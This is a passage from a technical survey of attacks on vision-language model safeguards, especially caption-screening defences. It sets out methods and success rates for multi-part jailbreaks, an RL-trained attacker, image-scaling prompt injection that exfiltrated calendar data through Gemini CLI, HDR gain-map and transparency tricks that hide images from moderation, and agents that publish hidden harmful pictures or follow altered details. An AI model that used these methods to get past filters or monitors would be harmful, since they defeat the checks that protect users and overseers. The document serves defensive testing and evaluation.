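Derya and Sunar also proposed a new detector and tested it against an attacker who knew all its details. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Testing against such an attacker is better than using old attacks alone, but the 7% figure still comes from the detector's own designers, as JBShield's 0% did.

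In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues made a separate attack for each of several safeguards in vision-language models. The first uses a typed prompt to ask for two contrasting answers to a harmful request, one of which is likely to be harmful. The second uses an image optimised with the aim of making it act like a malicious system prompt. The third tells the model to repeat an optimised string in its answer, which is intended to make a moderation filter classify the answer as safe.

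They measured the parts separately and together on six open models. The rates below are percentages of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | No attack | Image | Typed framing | Filter string | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.5 | 90.0 | 72.5 | 32.5 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 37.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
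| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 57.5 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the parts work well together, and the full attack averages 72.9%, higher than any single part. But the combination beat the best single part on only three models. It tied on two and did much worse on Qwen-VL-Chat. An attacker who chose the best single part for each model would average 71.3%, close to the full attack. Together with the failed combination against ECSO, this suggests that testers should report individual attacks as well as joint ones and count whichever works best.

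The open models had no separate moderation filters, so the filter string was of little use there. On nine commercial models, most with additional safeguards, human judges found that the full attack succeeded about 52% of the time. None of these systems was a captioning defence. A text filter on captions might have a similar weakness if the captioner copied an optimised string from an image, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that. Their string also worked inconsistently, with one version getting past the moderation model LlamaGuard3 on 100% of the prompts in one dataset and 5% in another.

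An attacker can also learn from its earlier attempts. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to write attacks on GPT-4o. The model writes the text sent to GPT-4o and a prompt for an image generator, and a judge scores GPT-4o's answer. In the first stage of training, other model calls diagnose failed attacks and rewrite the attacker's general instructions. In the second, reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights to raise the score.

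MM-SafetyBench's original images succeeded against GPT-4o 10.1% of the time, while the trained attacker, with two rounds per question, succeeded 82.0% of the time (81.0% in the abstract). Much of the increase came from training, since an untrained version of the attacker reached 35.4%. The questions were the same throughout, but testing with only the fixed images would have made GPT-4o look fairly safe.

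Cui and colleagues then reused the attacker, without further training, against GPT-4o with four defences. The attack success rate fell to 52.7% with AdaShield, 49.2% with VLMGuard-R1 (which rewrites prompts), 54.2% with Llama Guard 4 and 64.2% with LlavaGuard (which also screens images). These rates may underestimate the method because the attacker could not adapt to the defences.

None of the four defences used captioning. The method could be used on a captioning defence with little change, because training needs only a score for the final answer and doesn't depend on gradients through the caption. But it would need many calls to the pipeline and to an image generator.

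### What a full test would include

A full test of ECSO would attack every step and record each step's output. Without those records, a tester can't tell whether an image worked by changing the first answer, getting past the harm check or affecting the caption.

| Step | What the attacker tries to get | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | A harmful answer that looks innocuous | Harm in the first answer, before any check |
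| Harm check | A "no" for a harmful answer | The verdict, with and without the image |
| Captioning | A false setting, an instruction or a hidden request | The full caption |
| Final answer | A harmful answer based on the caption | Harm in the replacement answer |

Before optimising images, testers can write their own captions and feed them to the final step, as in the two-part attack described earlier. If none of these captions leads to a harmful answer, there is little reason to optimise images to produce them.

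The next test is a joint attack, which should use the same image and text throughout the pipeline because two attacks that work separately can interfere with each other. When gradients are available, the tester can use the joint loss introduced earlier, but should also try working on one step at a time and training an attacker on the final score. The tester also needs fixed controls, including no image, a blank image, and the same harm check and second request without a caption.

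Testing a captioning defence with one captioner isn't enough. In Zhang and colleagues' code tasks with the rabbit photograph, ECSO reduced attack success from 72% to 6% on gpt-4o-mini but only from 57% to 27% on gemini-2.5-flash, leaving about 8% and 47% of the original successes. Each model served as its own captioner, so these results don't show whether the difference came from the captioning or the harm check. Swapping captioners while keeping the downstream model fixed would separate the two effects and show whether an attack image transfers between captioners.

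Repeated sampling matters when a user can ask again. Zhang and colleagues set the models to choose their most probable token, so repeating a request would mostly have produced the same answer. Many services sample randomly. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $s_i$ on each independent attempt, the share of $N$ requests that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-s_i)^k\right]$$

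An average attack success rate of 6% doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If three out of 50 requests always succeed and the rest never do, more attempts make no difference, but if every request has a 6% chance on each attempt, ten attempts raise the success rate to about 46%. Testers should therefore report results for one attempt and for several.

Testers should use the same settings for harmless requests, including ones that merely look suspicious. A developer who adds a decoy or a stricter prompt to stop an attack has changed the defence and has to measure refusals again. Testers should also read some of the refusals, since an unrelated image might confuse a model without making it more cautious about harm.

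More than one judge should score every condition, including the undefended model. Human judges and LlamaGuard-3-8B gave Yang and colleagues' full attack similar average success rates over 17 models, 58.5% and 60.0%, but they disagreed widely on some models. The humans found a rate of 20% on GPT-4.1, where LlamaGuard found 40%, and 47.5% on GPT-4V, where LlamaGuard found 22.5%. Having people inspect disputed answers would be especially useful for code, where a scaffold can look like a successful attack.

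Fifty requests are too few to measure a low rate precisely. If the true rate is about 6%, estimating it to within three percentage points takes roughly 240 independent requests. Testers can compare two attacks with fewer if they use the same requests for both and publish the paired results.

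## Moderation services that see a different image from the reader

A caption-screening pipeline depends on the captioner and the downstream model working from the same picture. But the two may decode, resize or crop the same file differently and end up with different pixels. An attacker who knows about such a difference can get a harmless caption without optimising a perturbation against the captioner. Researchers have found such differences in commercial services, mostly between what a machine processes and what a person sees. None tested a captioning defence, so their results are indirect evidence about one.

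### How one file becomes two pictures

Many models shrink large images before processing them. BLIP, for example, works at 384 by 384 pixels. Suppose a captioner shrinks a screenshot from 1,536 pixels wide to 384, while the downstream model reads it at full size. Letters 12 pixels tall would shrink to 3 pixels, too small for the captioner to read. The caption would leave out a sentence written in letters that size, but the downstream model could still act on it.

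Cropping can have a similar effect. CLIP's standard preprocessing scales an image's shorter side to the model's input size and keeps the central square. If the image is twice as wide as it is tall, this removes the left and right quarters. A downstream model that adds blank borders instead of cropping would still receive them. Both examples are calculations, not results from a tested system.

A file can also contain more than one version of its colours. Some formats store a transparency value for each pixel, and a program that ignores these values reads colours that an ordinary viewer would hide. Many phone photographs include extra data for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens, which can display brighter highlights than standard screens, but a program without HDR support reads only the standard version.

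Even when the pixels are identical, two visual encoders can turn them into different features. Processing the file consistently does nothing about that difference.

### Averaging four pixels into one

The simplest way to halve an image's width and height is to replace each block of four pixels with their average. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), these two blocks become the same grey:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 200\\ 200 & 0\end{pmatrix} \to 100 \qquad \begin{pmatrix}100 & 100\\ 100 & 100\end{pmatrix} \to 100$$

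If an attacker writes a word in checkered blocks on a plain grey background, the word is visible at full size and disappears when the image shrinks.

Averaging can also bring out a pattern:

$$\begin{pmatrix}40 & 160\\ 150 & 50\end{pmatrix} \to 100 \qquad \begin{pmatrix}60 & 180\\ 170 & 70\end{pmatrix} \to 120$$

The pixels within each block differ by up to 120, so a difference of 20 between neighbouring blocks is hard to notice in the noise. Averaging removes the noise and leaves only the difference between the blocks.

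People blur fine detail too, especially from a distance, so plain averaging doesn't hide much from them. Attackers get a stronger effect from methods that give pixels unequal weights. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, calculates each new pixel from a square of 16. When the image library OpenCV uses it to shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height, the four middle pixels of each square have a combined weight of about 1.41 and the twelve outer ones about −0.41. Take a dark square with a brightness of 20 throughout and raise the four middle pixels to 80. Its average brightness is only 35, but the new pixel comes out at

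$$1.41 \times 80 - 0.41 \times 20 \approx 105$$

An area that looked almost black becomes mid-grey.

### Instructions that appear when the image shrinks

Researchers presented image-scaling attacks at the USENIX security conference in 2019, when the usual target was an image classifier. *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026), an article on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, illustrates them with a picture of sheep that turns into a white wolf after scaling.

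The security company Trail of Bits used the technique to give instructions to vision-language models. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) lists successful attacks on these products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool
- Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
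- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent service

The attacker starts with a picture that has large dark areas. A program adjusts the pixels that most affect the scaled-down image, so that scaling turns the dark background red but leaves the letters of a hidden instruction black. At full size, the contrast is too low for the user to notice the text.

The attack has to suit the product's scaling method, and image libraries implement the same method in different ways. An outsider can learn how a closed product prepares its images. Trail of Bits sent each system test images such as checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and worked out the method from the distortions that came back.

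In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture, and the hidden instruction made the tool send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. The researchers had connected the tool to Zapier, an automation service, with a default configuration that approves every action without asking the user, so the theft depended on that setting as well as on the scaling attack. The article reports demonstrations without success rates, and its tests date from August 2025, so the same products may handle images differently now.

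In these tests the person saw the large image and the model received the small one. A captioner that received the same small image could also read the instruction, and a text filter might then block it. If the captioner worked from the original file, the filter would miss the instruction. This could easily happen when a developer runs a captioner on the uploaded file and then sends that file to a commercial model whose vendor shrinks it. Dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, and audio conversion are also open to this kind of attack, according to the abstract of a later talk on the same work, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025).

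### A harmless photograph with a harmful HDR version

*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes DRJanus, an attack that puts two unrelated pictures in one file. An HDR photograph usually contains a standard image and a gain map, which specifies how much the viewer's device should brighten or darken each pixel to produce the HDR version. The two versions are meant to show the same scene, but DRJanus calculates a gain map that turns the standard image into a different one.

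Let $B$ be a colour value in the standard image and $T$ the value the attacker wants an HDR screen to show, both between 0 and 1. At full strength, the device calculates

$$H = (B + \delta)\,2^{g} - \delta$$

where $g$ is the value from the gain map and $\delta$ is a small constant stored in the file. The attacker sets $H$ equal to $T$ and solves for $g$:

$$g = \log_2 \frac{T + \delta}{B + \delta}$$

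With $\delta = 1/64$, turning a white pixel black takes a $g$ of about −6.02, and turning a black pixel white takes about +6.02. Without $\delta$, a black pixel would stay black however large the gain. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or test queries, because the calculation involves only the file format.

A screen applies the gain map in full only when it has as much spare brightness as the file requires, and a partial effect would mix the two pictures. Shen and colleagues set the requirement to 1.01 times the brightness of ordinary white, which their Apple screen met at its default of 1.2. With a requirement of 1.5, that screen would have applied only about 45% of the effect. The researchers also kept the hidden picture at ordinary brightness so that it wouldn't stand out. Ten people compared 20 of the resulting images with the originals on HDR devices, and none noticed a difference.

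The researchers chose 100 sexual images that all six commercial moderation services flagged when sent as ordinary pictures, then hid each one as the HDR version of a harmless file. They also tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, by prompting them to classify the content. For comparison, they ran AlphaDog, an older attack that hides a picture with transparency values. The table shows the share of the 100 images that each system detected.

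| System | Hidden picture sent as an ordinary image | DRJanus file | AlphaDog file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft Azure, Google and Alibaba | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The other eight vision-language models | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All nine models called every DRJanus file non-sensitive. All 100 colour files used the same harmless photograph as their standard image. A greyscale version of the attack used a plain white image throughout, with the same results. A system that ignores the gain map was therefore judging the same two images repeatedly. The test shows that these systems read only the standard image, and that they judged it correctly.

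The researchers also used DRJanus files to test two kinds of attack on five AI agents, with 120 cases of each kind. In the first, the user asked for a document such as a newsletter or product catalogue, using only pictures suitable for a general audience. Four agents published the harmful picture at least 98.33% of the time. The fifth, DeepSeek Harness, did so 31.67% of the time. It often inspected the file's metadata, and its runs averaged 42 tool calls, compared with 7.9 to 11.2 for the others. In the second, the user saw the correct details on an HDR screen, but the standard image contained altered ones, such as a different email recipient. The agents followed the altered details in 95% to 100% of cases.

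### From a human viewer to a downstream model

DRJanus applies directly to captioners that screen pictures before people see them. If the captioner reads the standard image and readers have HDR screens, the filter approves pictures without checking the version those readers see. This requires the gain map to remain in the file after upload. Platforms that remove it or convert pictures to the standard range also remove the hidden version.

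Hiding a request in an image's gain map doesn't by itself defeat a pipeline in which a model writes the answer. If the captioner and the downstream model both ignore the gain map, both receive the harmless photograph, and the hidden request never reaches the model meant to answer it. The attacker would need a downstream model that decodes the HDR version and a captioner that doesn't. Agents with file tools may be an exception, since DeepSeek Harness sometimes recovered the HDR picture on its own.

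The AlphaDog results are more worrying for caption screening because the mismatch is between two automated components, which is what an attacker on a caption-screening pipeline needs. OpenAI's moderation service detected none of the hidden pictures, while GPT-6 Astra detected all of them in the same files. The model's software probably applies the transparency values, while the moderation service ignores them. Shen and colleagues asked the models only to classify the pictures, and a moderation service isn't a captioner, so the results don't give a success rate for such an attack. They do show that the mismatch is realistic for current products.

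DRJanus could also make planted images harder for people to spot. In a separate demonstration, the researchers optimised an image against Qwen3.8-27B, used it as the standard version, and put an innocent meme in the HDR version. The model wrote the attacker's sentence, while a person with an HDR screen would see only the meme. An attacker who hides a perturbation this way doesn't need to keep it small.

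The researchers detect DRJanus by decoding both versions and comparing their local structure after removing differences in brightness. They use the largest mismatch anywhere in the picture, so that the check can detect a changed price or email address in an otherwise identical image. The check caught all 600 attack files and wrongly flagged one of 134 ordinary phone photographs. When attackers who knew the method tried to hide changes to individual characters, one attempt in 100 succeeded. Checking each version separately for harmful content would be weaker, since two harmless-looking versions can still give different instructions.

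### Simple changes that defeat a classifier

A moderation service can also fail when it receives the same picture as the reader. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) tested OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch with seven basic edits that require no knowledge of the service. Three are fixed: converting to greyscale, inverting the colours, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The other four have adjustable strength: two kinds of blur, random noise, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

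The researchers sent 1,000 pornographic images to each service and kept those it flagged (912 for OpenAI, 962 for Amazon and 985 for Google). The evasion rate is the share of those flagged images that the service accepted as safe after the edit. For the adjustable edits, the researchers used the strongest version that kept the structural similarity score (1 for identical images) above a set minimum. The salt-and-pepper figures below use a minimum of 0.6.

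| Edit | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

The fixed edits rarely worked, apart from colour inversion against Amazon. Noise was much more effective, but it visibly degraded the images. With no limit on the damage, random noise eventually changed OpenAI's verdict on every flagged image, but this result means little because a picture with enough noise no longer shows anything.

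OpenAI's service did worse on other material. Inverting the colours succeeded 34.66% of the time on sexual, violent and self-harm images from UnsafeBench, and the self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service. Inversion succeeded 21.47% of the time on Hateful Memes, a set of pictures with text, but that figure shouldn't count as evidence about hate speech. According to OpenAI's documentation, its hate category covers only text. Alecci and colleagues submitted the memes as images, so the service must have flagged them for something else, such as violence.

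These tests measure how easily noise or inverted colours stop a classifier from recognising content that people still can. They don't rely on a processing mismatch, because a person would see the same altered image as the classifier. A captioner might also describe an inverted photograph wrongly, but that helps an attacker only if the downstream model still understands it.

The published rates show how much two services can disagree about the same images. Amazon's service accepted about 423 of the inverted images it had originally flagged. Google's accepted about 62 of those it had originally flagged and at most 15 that it had not, so no more than 77 in total. Amazon's service must therefore have accepted at least 346 inverted images that Google's flagged. Their different categories and thresholds probably account for some of the gap.

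### One set of pixels for every component

The best defense against a processing mismatch is to prepare the image once. The pipeline decodes the file, fixes how transparency and dynamic range are rendered, crops and resizes the image, and then gives the same pixels to the captioner and the downstream model. It discards the original so that no later component can decode it differently. Anyone who also views the image should see the same version. Shen and colleagues recommend either this approach or their method of comparing the two versions, and Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of what the model receives.

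Giving the captioner and the downstream model the same image would stop a scaling attack from showing them different content. The shared image could still contain a hidden instruction, but the captioner might copy it into the caption, where the filter could find it. Trail of Bits also advises requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, which limits the damage if the filter misses the instruction.

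Preparing the image once is hard when the models need different input sizes. If the pipeline produces a 1,024-pixel image and the captioner then shrinks it to 384, the models again process different images. The developer can choose models that accept the same size, or reduce the image to the smaller size for both and lose small print that an honest user may be asking about. The developer can also cut a large image into tiles and caption each one at full resolution, but this requires more calls. With a commercial model, the developer can't control what happens after the upload, but can keep images small enough that the vendor has no reason to shrink them. Trail of Bits prefers limiting upload size over scaling images, and warns against relying on a supposedly safer scaling method.

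Even when the captioner and the answering model receive identical pixels, their encoders can still process them differently. To get a harmless caption and a harmful answer from the same image, the attacker then has to exploit a difference between the models, using a perturbation or a picture that one of them interprets more accurately than the other.

Using the same encoder for both would reduce that difference but not eliminate it, because the captioner can encode a detail correctly and still leave it out of the caption.
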